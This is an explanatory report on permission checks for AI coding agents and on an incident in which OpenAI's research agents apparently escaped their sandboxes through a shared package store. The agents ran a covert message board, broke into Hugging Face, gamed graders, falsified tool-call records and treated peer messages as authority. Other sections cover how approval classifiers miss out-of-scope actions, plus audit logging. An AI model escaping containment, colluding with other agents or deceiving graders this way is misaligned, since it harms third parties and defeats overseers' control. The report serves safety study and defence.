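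Many users turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. According to Wu and colleagues, the same research shows that experienced users approve automatically more often but also interrupt more often. In their own survey, 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and step in when necessary. Some people who skip the prompts are therefore still supervising, but they may notice a deletion only after it has happened.

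Even an attentive person often can't judge an approval request. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval contributed to 80, and prompts that didn't reveal the command's effects contributed to 31. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most approval prompts in real products show only a raw command on a single line.

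People seem to engage more with something they can read. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This shows that they aren't approving everything by reflex, but not that they catch more dangers, since they may be rejecting plans because they dislike the design.

Letting users write their own rules in advance has not solved the problem either. In Yan's experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the day's goals, such as reading bank activity to help with a travel budget. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary of the results, the users' rules blocked less overreach than either individual prompts or automated review. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", so they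 were still prompted, and they explicitly approved most of the overreach.

### Automated approvers

If people approve nearly everything, a program may be better at blocking dangerous commands. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and the testers blocked six that it allowed. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that it later became the default on every plan.

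Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the project's own files without a check. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the checking model, a classifier that receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something. It also removes the results of tool calls, because an outsider could have planted instructions in them. The classifier therefore lacks some useful facts. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 4417, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent looked the number up or guessed it.

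The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. The second reasons about the actions the first has flagged and releases most of them. In results Anthropic published in March, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, and adding the second cut this to 0.4%. But the second stage also released some actions it should have blocked, which raised the share of real overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic tested only 52 such actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

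In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a weak sign of consent as sufficient. It sometimes mistook a request to "clean up" a proposed code change for consent to overwrite the code's shared history. Dana's request to clean up the test database could lead to the same mistake.

OpenAI has a similar system for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates how it works inside the company with a sample of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The checker reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720. In a test, the checker caught 90.3% of invented overeager actions.

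An independent test produced much worse results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave deliberately vague maintenance tasks to Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three products' checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions outside the intended scope. The researchers then had the checkers judge the same actions again, with and without an added sentence in each request stating its limits, for example that the agent could delete only files in the development environment that belonged to a particular person and component.

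| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved: vague request → limits stated | Authorised actions blocked: vague request → limits stated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The checkers are not fully consistent between runs. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions in the first run, then 10 and 16 of the same 24 in two repeats.

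Most of the errors under vague requests came from missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that was not in the request or anything the agent had read. Switching to a stronger model did not provide the missing rule. Codex's checker missed 77 of 84 actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. As Claude Code's checker, Claude Opus 5.5 missed only one of 24, but it did so by failing to give verdicts, which Claude Code treats as refusals. It also blocked far more legitimate work.

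These results are compatible with Anthropic's 89% because Anthropic tested commands that looked dangerous to any careful reader, whereas Yang and colleagues tested commands that were wrong only because they broke a limit the user hadn't stated. An automated approver can check every command equally carefully, which people can't, but it can't check for a limit the user never wrote down. The user might know the limit, but Yang and colleagues did not test whether people would catch the same actions.

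Stating the limits did not prevent every error. Codex's checker rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorised but approved 16 of them, mostly because their effects seemed small or reversible. This is a reasonable way to limit damage, but it lets the agent exceed its mandate when the harm looks minor.

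Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Auto mode is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, so a user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

### When to ask, and whom

By the time an approval gate stops an agent, the agent has already chosen an action. If it stops to ask earlier, it can find out what the user wants before it settles on a plan. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to ask when instructions were ambiguous. Their most common reason for interrupting an agent was that it had misunderstood the task. Only about a third had interrupted one because it was about to run a risky command.

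Asking early can also improve the work. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 maintenance tasks with the limits stated, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action. Claude Code left the system in the correct final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%, and Codex in 99%, up from 34%. One question that gets the user to state such a limit could replace many later prompts. But the researchers took the limits from the benchmark's answer key, and a real user's reply might be incomplete or wrong.

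The agent should ask someone with authority over whatever is at risk. Dana can say which test tables she wants deleted, but she can't authorise deleting the finance team's data, and if the agent asks her about `refund_samples`, she may approve the deletion without knowing what the table is for. The agent should tell the finance team what it found and what it proposes to do, because a bare command would inform them no better than most approval prompts do.

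### What a question costs

Questions interrupt people, and an agent that asks about everything is hardly worth using. OpenAI's Confirmation Consent test treats it as a fault when an agent asks for permission although the task is clear and no policy requires confirmation. OpenAI describes this as a way of avoiding the task and uses the test to see whether a monitor can detect the behaviour from the model's reasoning. Guessing without asking can do much more harm. When GPT-5.6 Sol failed to find the three virtual machines it was supposed to delete, it could have asked one question, but instead it killed processes and removed code on three others.

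A simple rule compares the two costs. The agent should ask when

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *L* is the loss if it is, and *c* is the cost of the interruption. Dividing by *L* gives a threshold: ask when *p* is greater than *c*/*L*. Suppose a question takes $10 worth of someone's time. The losses below are also invented.

| Action | Loss if wrong | Ask when the chance of being wrong exceeds |
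|---|---|---|
| Deleting a test table that a script can recreate | $20 | 50% |
| Deleting `refund_samples` when a tested backup exists | $200 | 5% |
| Deleting `refund_samples` with no backup | $5,000 | 0.2% |

An agent that is 99% sure it should delete a table should ask first only if the table has no backup. Backups therefore reduce how often the agent needs to ask, as well as the damage from mistaken deletions.

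The rule assumes that the person always gives the right answer. If people catch only a fraction *q* of the errors they are asked about, asking is worthwhile only when *q* × *p* × *L* > *c*. With *q* at 13.6%, the rate in Anthropic's experiment, the threshold in the last row rises from 0.2% to about 1.5%. At 5%, the rate after many prompts, it rises to 4%. These figures are probably too pessimistic, because people should judge a clear question about one odd table more reliably than a dangerous command in a stream of routine prompts. But they show that a needless question does harm beyond the time it takes, because it makes the answers to later questions less reliable.

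Combining questions helps. The agent could ask Dana once about all 41 tables, listing the 40 from the nightly tests together and pointing out that the other belongs to the finance team. Asking about each table separately would cost $410 and teach her to click without reading.

The rule depends on the agent's estimate of *p*, and an agent biased towards finishing its task may underestimate it, as Mythos 5 seems to have done when it lowered its estimate under questioning. A company should therefore not leave the whole calculation to the agent. It can require the agent to ask before making any irreversible change to something that belongs to someone else, however confident the agent is. The formula also doesn't account for who bears the loss. Saving Dana $10 of her time doesn't entitle the agent to risk the finance team's data, even when a loss is unlikely.

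Agents in AuthorizationBench overstepped less often in runs where they asked questions. This is some evidence that asking helps agents stay within their authority, but the benchmark can't show that the questions caused the difference.

### When nobody replies

If nobody answers, the agent should leave the action undone and continue with whatever doesn't depend on it. Dana's agent could delete the 40 leftover tables while it waits for an answer about the other one. The agent shouldn't treat silence as consent or as evidence of danger. When Codex's automated reviewer times out, OpenAI's harness reports this separately from a refusal and includes a message to the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

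The harness also needs to limit how long an agent can keep trying after being refused. Codex ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. Claude Code hands over to a person after repeated refusals, or shuts the session down if it is running in the background with no one to ask. Shutting down is safe for most coding work, but a company that runs agents overnight on urgent tasks should name a person who will answer their requests.

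A late reply may no longer fit the situation, so the harness has to recheck the conditions before it acts. Agno failed to do this. The harness should also store the reply outside the agent's transcript, because the reply could be lost when the transcript is condensed. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which programs that condense long transcripts kept on average only 17% of the limits users had set.

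A refusal can be ambiguous too. If the finance team rejects the deletion of `refund_samples`, the agent might conclude that it should empty the table instead. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out the whole approach. Approvals can be ambiguous in the same way, so when a Codex user reverses one of the reviewer's refusals, the override covers only a single retry of that exact action, and similar actions still need a review.

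If the task is impossible, no reply will help. The agent then needs instructions that let it give up without penalty and a working way to do so, which the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 lacked in Anthropic's hacking exercise.

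## Sandboxes and shared systems: the OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion

An agent with an impossible task, nobody to ask and no way to give up should do little harm as long as it stays in a sandbox. In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, many of them on hacking exercises that no model had solved. About 700 of these agents helped break into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. They got out of their sandboxes through the service that supplied their software.

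### How a shared service weakens a sandbox

A sandbox should isolate the code inside it from other sandboxes as well as from outside systems. This is easy if the code needs nothing from outside. But an agent that writes software will constantly need packages, the ready-made components that most programs rely on. If the sandbox lets the agent download packages from the public internet, the agent can also reach many other systems there.

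OpenAI dealt with this by running Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog, inside its research network. When an agent asked for a package, Artifactory fetched it from the internet and kept a copy. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that agents could then install software without contacting public sites directly.

The arrangement left two gaps. Artifactory could reach the internet but the agents couldn't, so an agent that got Artifactory to fetch something other than a package had internet access in practice. Artifactory was then a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's story. It also served many sandboxes at once and stored what they requested, so agents could see traces of one another's work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) notes that Artifactory does not keep its users' activity separate.

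Communication between sandboxes greatly increases the risk of escape. As an illustration, suppose 1,000 agents each have a 0.1% chance of finding a way out. If they are isolated, one escapes on average. If they can share discoveries, the chance that at least one of them finds a way out is 1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000, or about 63%, and then all 1,000 can use it. The average number of escapes rises from 1 to about 630. This calculation leaves out the danger that agents can combine partial discoveries that would be useless separately.

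### The first message board

The incident began during training, when a model attempts huge numbers of tasks and high scores reinforce the behaviour that earned them. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but its sandbox had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally set an impossible task. The agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the files but failed, and in the process left a file of its own there.

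Four days later, another agent could not find a protein database and guessed that an agent elsewhere might have it. It left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login that let them write to Artifactory, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw.

By 26 May, agents had drawn partly on information from the message board to find a flaw that made Artifactory send requests to outside addresses. On the same day, agents with limited web access through a different service found six Hugging Face login tokens that users had exposed publicly, and used them to set up a relay on Hugging Face's own site. Agents were already using strangers' credentials during training, though OpenAI has no evidence that this contributed to the July intrusion.

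In late June, agents began attacking Artifactory itself while working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. A fault in how Artifactory renewed access tokens let them make themselves administrators, and they installed extensions that ran their commands. On 4 July their traffic overloaded Artifactory and it went down.

OpenAI's engineers found the break-in, blocked the faulty route, withdrew the shared login and switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory, which wiped the message board. An internal team had noticed the board and some of the internet access in late May, but the people leading the July response did not understand their significance. OpenAI restarted the hacking tests on 7 July.

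Agents were on the internet again within about a day. They also rebuilt the message board by creating folders in Artifactory and using the folder names as messages. According to METR, this took only the permissions an agent needs to install packages. The engineers had fixed the faults they knew about, but Artifactory still fetched things from the internet and served many sandboxes.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

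About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests.

METR traced the main message board to one agent. After hours of work, the agent concluded that its task was impossible because the flaw it was supposed to exploit could not reveal the answer. It then created a folder whose name was a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

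On 9 July two agents separately took control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox, so the sandbox had failed as well as the store beside it. Agents also broke into an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online without a login. They used it as a base for further attacks, though Modal's platform remained secure. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a July update to its first public statement that the agents used a total of four exposed accounts on four other services during the intrusion. They only read data from two of them.

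The next day, an agent found 14 Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Hugging Face's servers automatically process datasets that users upload. On 11 July, an agent uploaded one that made a server return its private files, including credentials. By that afternoon, agents could run commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one part of the system to having administrator-level access to several clusters, which are groups of servers managed together.

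The agents ran code on 41 server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for databases, cloud services and the company's internal messaging. Each step relied on a different kind of weakness.

| What the agents got past | Kind of weakness |
|---|---|
| The separation between sandboxes | A shared store in which one agent could leave messages for others |
| The block on internet access | A service that would contact outside addresses for them |
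| The login to Hugging Face | Tokens that users had exposed in public |
| The limits on what a Hugging Face user can do | Unsafe processing of uploaded datasets |
| The limits on one compromised server | Powerful credentials within that server's reach |

The attack weakened partly by luck. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July. METR could not find out why, but thinks some outside process probably ended them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the following day.

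Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. It had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. A Hugging Face employee noticed that the agent had issued every destructive cloud command as a dry run, which simulates the command without carrying it out.

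### Access inside OpenAI's own cluster

Agents also attacked OpenAI's research systems. On 9 July, one replaced a trusted piece of test software in Artifactory with its own version so that the target it had to hack would load it, but OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did. On 13 July, agents stole the key that Artifactory uses to sign administrator tokens, and some of the stolen key material stayed in a part of Artifactory that anyone on the network could read.

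Six days later, agents running a different unreleased model found the leftovers and used them to make themselves administrators again. They then gained full control of a research cluster and access to its stored credentials. OpenAI's timeline records agents reading 956 stored secrets that day. The agents also created network connections that may have exposed part of the internal system to the internet.

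These agents belonged to a different test and ran on a different model from the earlier ones, but they could start where those had finished because ending a run does not remove what its agents have left in a shared system. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the hacking tests, and the next day it discovered that its agents were linked to the Hugging Face intrusion. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found the link when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI's customer data was not affected.

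### The causes OpenAI identified

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns in the models' behaviour: cheating for reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

Researchers call the cheating reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the people who set the task did not intend. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the testing setup, copied the original and got a high score. In another, an agent had to set a particular time for a post on a mock social media site, but the site offered no way to do this. The agent found that its browser had full control of the machine and used this to change the time.

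Both agents earned a reward, so training made similar conduct more likely. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the internal model and found that this kind of probing had become more common as the run went on.

The agents' persistence mattered most on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym's 898 tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there. OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up, and it had not trained them well to recognise a broken task and stop.

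Agents with higher reasoning effort were more likely to use the message board. This supports the suspicion that extra reasoning does more harm when an agent is stuck, a situation AuthorizationBench mostly did not test. Part of the effect may be due to agents that work longer having more time to come across the board.

OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of legitimate training. It trains its models to use an official tool to divide a task among several agents, and the models seem to have carried the habit into settings where the tool was switched off. During the training run that OpenAI reviewed, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with agents working on other tasks, rose sharply.

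The agents also treated one another's messages as authority. One agent was preparing to run code on Hugging Face's systems when it reasoned that its instructions covered the exercise's target but not Hugging Face, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote that "GO authorization" had arrived and continued. Under the rule that delegated authority can never grow, the message would not have authorised the first agent to continue, because its sender had no authority over Hugging Face.

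Other agents proceeded without even that excuse. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face with a leaked token was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, then added, "Yet goal solution." But some refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and did not take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

The intrusion did not improve the agents' scores. To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to retrieve a flag, as in Anthropic's hacking exercises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. OpenAI reports that most of them already had the correct flag. But they had read the benchmark's published paper and believed that a grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's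 version did not check this, so they could have passed by submitting the flag.

### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. METR states that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

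METR's findings differ from OpenAI's first account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In July OpenAI wrote that the models were trying to get the test's solutions, and its technical report still describes the attack as an attempt to steal them. METR looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Almost all of them were looking for information about the grader. This was the main motive for roughly 60%, while about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. A model classified the motives and METR did not check the results closely, but OpenAI's other August account also describes agents trying to satisfy the grader they imagined.

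This makes the agents' conduct more worrying, because an agent that learns how to deceive a grader can make any test result unreliable, whereas a stolen answer spoils only one.

METR also found much more self-sacrifice than a simple desire for reward would explain. Agents organised joint projects to deceive the grader, and some of these needed a volunteer to risk ruining its own task. Coordinators recruited agents that had little time left. One volunteer reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." An agent that wanted only its own best score would have refused or let others take the risk. But many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing the flag, which made the sacrifice smaller.

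This cooperation helps explain how quickly the attack grew. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them joined in. One agent gave this reason for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

OpenAI and METR differ on whether the agents falsified their records. Agents learned to make a transcript show one tool call while the system ran another. METR found clear examples in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it studied, though all were small tests. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders or monitors see. Both statements could be true if the monitors read a separate log, or if OpenAI means attempts to rewrite earlier entries, which METR never saw succeed. But OpenAI supplied the transcripts METR studied, and some of the tool results in them were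 false.

METR found no agent that tried to alert a human. Between three and six considered it, but decided it was not their job or that they had no way to do it. One agent that found a private key posted on the message board asking for the leak to be contained. If OpenAI had given the agents a way to contact a person and trained them to use it, a report from one agent might have been enough to end the attack.

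The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR cannot rule out that it misled the researchers. OpenAI limited the investigation mainly to the period up to 13 July, leaving out the models' training and the later attack on OpenAI's own cluster.

### Weak containment or misaligned models

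One explanation is that OpenAI failed to contain models that were doing roughly what it had asked. It set them hacking tasks, switched off their filters and connected them to a store with several undiscovered flaws. In its first statement, OpenAI suggested a similar explanation, describing the models as "hyperfocused" on the test. Later experiments provide some support. When OpenAI used the standing instructions and harness its customers get, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

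Reduced safeguards explain why the agents were willing to hack, but not why they chose an uninvolved company. METR reports that each agent was instructed to exploit one specified flaw in its assigned target. The agents' reasoning, which OpenAI and METR published in August, contradicts Forlini's claim in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". One agent wrote: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Some Claude models in Anthropic's exercises had excused their attacks by concluding that they were an intended part of the task, but METR saw no agent reach that conclusion in this intrusion.

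The behaviour also occurred outside hacking tests. The agents that left the first notes in May were working on spreadsheets and protein data, and they too tried to get around a network restriction when they got stuck. In July, a few agents refused to attack while the rest, in the same environment, went ahead, which shows that weak containment did not force them to.

The agents still observed some limits. They made only dry runs of destructive commands, and they dropped a plan to email the owner of a private dataset after one agent objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access. This makes malice an unlikely explanation. The agents seem to have had some sense of what was wrong, but it usually gave way to the task and to pressure from other agents.

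Misalignment therefore explains what the agents tried to do, and poor containment let them succeed. OpenAI now accepts both explanations, much as Anthropic changed its view of its own incidents between July and September. A company that blamed only the sandbox could repair it and then give the same model an ordinary employee's account, where the model could misuse its access without having to escape. During routine coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol had already searched for credentials that nobody had told it to use.

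Better instructions alone are not enough either. If a hundredfold reduction had applied evenly to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would still have attacked it. Seven agents could have shared far less work, and the message board might never have started. But a single agent both found the 14 tokens and discovered how to make Hugging Face's server reveal its files.

### What OpenAI changed

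On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off outside network access for its research sandboxes. It later removed Artifactory from them. OpenAI also stopped all use of the internal model and models derived from it, and paused reinforcement learning, which trains models using rewards, on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August its largest planned run was still on hold.

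The new design assumes that agents will break into some part of the system. Untrusted code has to run in its own virtual machine, with independent network controls around the sandbox and the whole cluster. High-risk work is not allowed to reach the internet, either directly or through another service, as was possible through Artifactory. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes still share. Some tasks can use a store of saved web pages, and the company will have to prevent agents from escaping through that service.

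OpenAI now requires reasoning traces to be monitored whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. Its training also includes new graders that reward agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and new exercises that teach agents to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. These changes address the causes more directly than a better sandbox does.

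Most of the evidence that the changes work comes from replaying the incident. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the automatic reviewer in Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript it tested. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring using lessons from the incident, so these results may overstate how well the tools would detect a new kind of attack. The August reports describe plans to have AI agents attack the rebuilt sandboxes but give no results.

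The evidence from later models is mixed. GPT-6 Astra respected limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol in several of OpenAI's tests, but GPT-6.1 Astra did worse again. OpenAI has not separated the effect of the new training from the effects of other differences between the models.

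## Records, detection and tracing an action to its source

OpenAI's agents began taking secrets from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, but OpenAI did not connect them with the intrusion until 20 July. By then its staff had noticed agents misbehaving in its own network on four occasions, the first in late May. After noticing an odd action, an investigator still has to find out who asked for it, under what authority, what the harness executed and what changed as a result.

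### What a record has to contain

The log in Dana's case held an account name, a time and a command, which shows only what the harness executed. Suppose the shop now keeps a proper audit record. Dana's agent has referred the deletion of `refund_samples` to the finance team. Priya, who works there, replies that the team has moved its data elsewhere, and she approves the deletion. The record of that one tool call could look like this:

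```
record 20417         previous record's hash: 9c1e47a7
time                 2026-03-12 14:09:31 UTC

WHO ASKED
  principal          Dana
  request            message 7731 ("...please clean it up")
  agent and run      db-agent, run 5521

UNDER WHAT AUTHORITY
  policy             version 14, drop_table: refer to owner
  approval           A-118 from Priya (finance), this call only
  times used         1 of 1

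WHAT THE HARNESS EXECUTED
  call               drop_table("test", "refund_samples")
  operation          88031, attempt 2 (attempt 1 timed out)
  credential         token 61, issued for run 5521

WHAT CHANGED
  database's reply   table dropped, 5,112 rows
  restore from       backup 0312
```

Dana and Priya both appear in the record because one asked for the work and the other had authority over the table. The last part of the record comes from the database because the agent might describe the result incorrectly. Each record also contains a hash of the one before it, a short fingerprint calculated from that record's text. If someone later alters record 20416, its hash will no longer match the copy in record 20417.

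In Shah and Kathrotia's proposed design, the harness also writes a record whenever text moves from one place to another, for example when a web page enters the model's input or a note goes into long-term memory. Each record holds hashes of the text that went in and came out. An investigator can then follow a planted instruction from a web page, through the agent's memory, to the action it caused.

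Existing logs often lack basic fields. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that ran old records of agents' work through a program that checks rules about the order of events. The records rarely included approvals and never included times, so the program could not check a rule such as "no deletion without an earlier approval" and could only flag risky types of action. They also cite a study of logs of failures by groups of agents, in which the best of three methods found the step responsible for the failure only 14.2% of the time.

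Shah and Kathrotia tested their own software on 240 runs into which they had introduced faults. Using fuller records than logs of tool calls, they located the causes and caught violations that those logs alone missed. The checks that didn't need a model took microseconds. Faults that arise on their own may be harder to trace than the ones they introduced.

### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

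The harness should write the record because the model may be wrong about what it read or why it acted. The harness should keep the record where the agent cannot change it. OpenAI's agents had administrator access to the package store Artifactory from 26 June until OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, so any log stored in Artifactory itself would have been unreliable for those nine days. In AISI's test, the agent edited its earlier GitHub posts after someone challenged its code.

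Hashes don't reveal tampering by someone who controls the whole store, because that person can alter an old record and recalculate every later hash to match. Shah and Kathrotia leave this case out of their design. A company can guard against it by regularly sending the latest hash to another organisation, which can then check whether the chain has changed.

The record also has to survive three ordinary events:

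- **Retries.** The first attempt to delete `refund_samples` timed out. Both attempts carry the operation number 88031, so an investigator can see that they belong to one deletion.
- **Delegation.** If Dana's agent hands the job to a second agent, the second agent's records need the first one's run number and the permissions it passed on. Without them, the trail ends at "another agent asked for this".
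- **Restarts.** A harness that returns to an earlier saved state removes the later turns from the transcript, but it cannot recall an email. If the audit record were part of the saved state, the restart would erase the evidence that the agent had sent one.

The server running the model often keeps intermediate calculations to avoid repeating them, and these can affect the agent's decisions after a restart. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which calculations left over from an abandoned line of work changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the text sent to the model no longer contained any of that work. An investigator with only the transcript could not have explained those decisions. Shah and Kathrotia therefore have the harness record which stored calculations were in use.

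Even a complete record of tool calls misses actions the agent takes by routes the harness doesn't log. An agent could also flood the log with trivial events. Shah and Kathrotia regard both problems as unsolved.

### How the 2026 incidents came to light

| Incident | First known action | First sign noticed | Who noticed, and how | When the affected party learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 April: an agent wrote a file to Artifactory | Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Hugging Face learned on 20 July that the agents were OpenAI's |
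| Hugging Face | 11 July: one of its servers gave an agent secret files | By 13 July | Its security team, with AI sorting its alerts | It found the intrusion itself |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April | 23 July | Anthropic, by searching 141,006 test runs | 27 July, for the two organisations Anthropic could reach |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | Anthropic, while gathering transcripts for METR | By September |
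| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | Its security team, from a general network alert | GitHub heard from AISI before the public did on 4 August |

Hugging Face and AISI noticed within about three days because they monitored for unusual activity in real time. Anthropic's delays ranged from about three to seven months because it had to search for incidents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

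OpenAI also had working live monitoring. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an alert on 27 June, when a security tool detected a port sweep (a systematic probe of a network for ways in). The responders traced it to the ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop, and two weeks later the agents reached Hugging Face's secrets.

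Neither this discovery nor the one in May reached the people who led the response when Artifactory failed a week later. OpenAI lacked a rule on who must be told of such a discovery and who may stop the test, and has since introduced one. After the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the approach of 27 June, when the test was allowed to continue because nobody had shown that it needed to stop.

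On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI did not know that the attacker was its own model, and it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data.

No outsider has checked OpenAI's account of the missed warnings. METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June and the alert on 19 July. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled them.

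Hugging Face also had warnings that it did not put together at first. Several security systems raised alerts during the attack, but nobody combined or escalated them in time, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the IT company noze's summary of Hugging Face's detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Hugging Face credits the eventual discovery to a language model that sorts its alerts and to the links between the signals the model picked out. The agents did most of their work over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day.

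The logs were also hard to read. The agents had compressed and encoded their traffic, so a simple search found only a quarter of the secrets they had taken. The investigators found the rest after reproducing the encoding. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator's copies of attack commands from an attack. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, on its own computers. A company that plans to rely on AI in an investigation should test beforehand whether its model will do the work.

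### Searching old transcripts

Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's disclosure and found the first three incidents within a day. Anthropic reports that the two affected organisations it could reach had noticed nothing. But PyPI's own security systems had removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour, although they could not have identified an AI company's test as its source.

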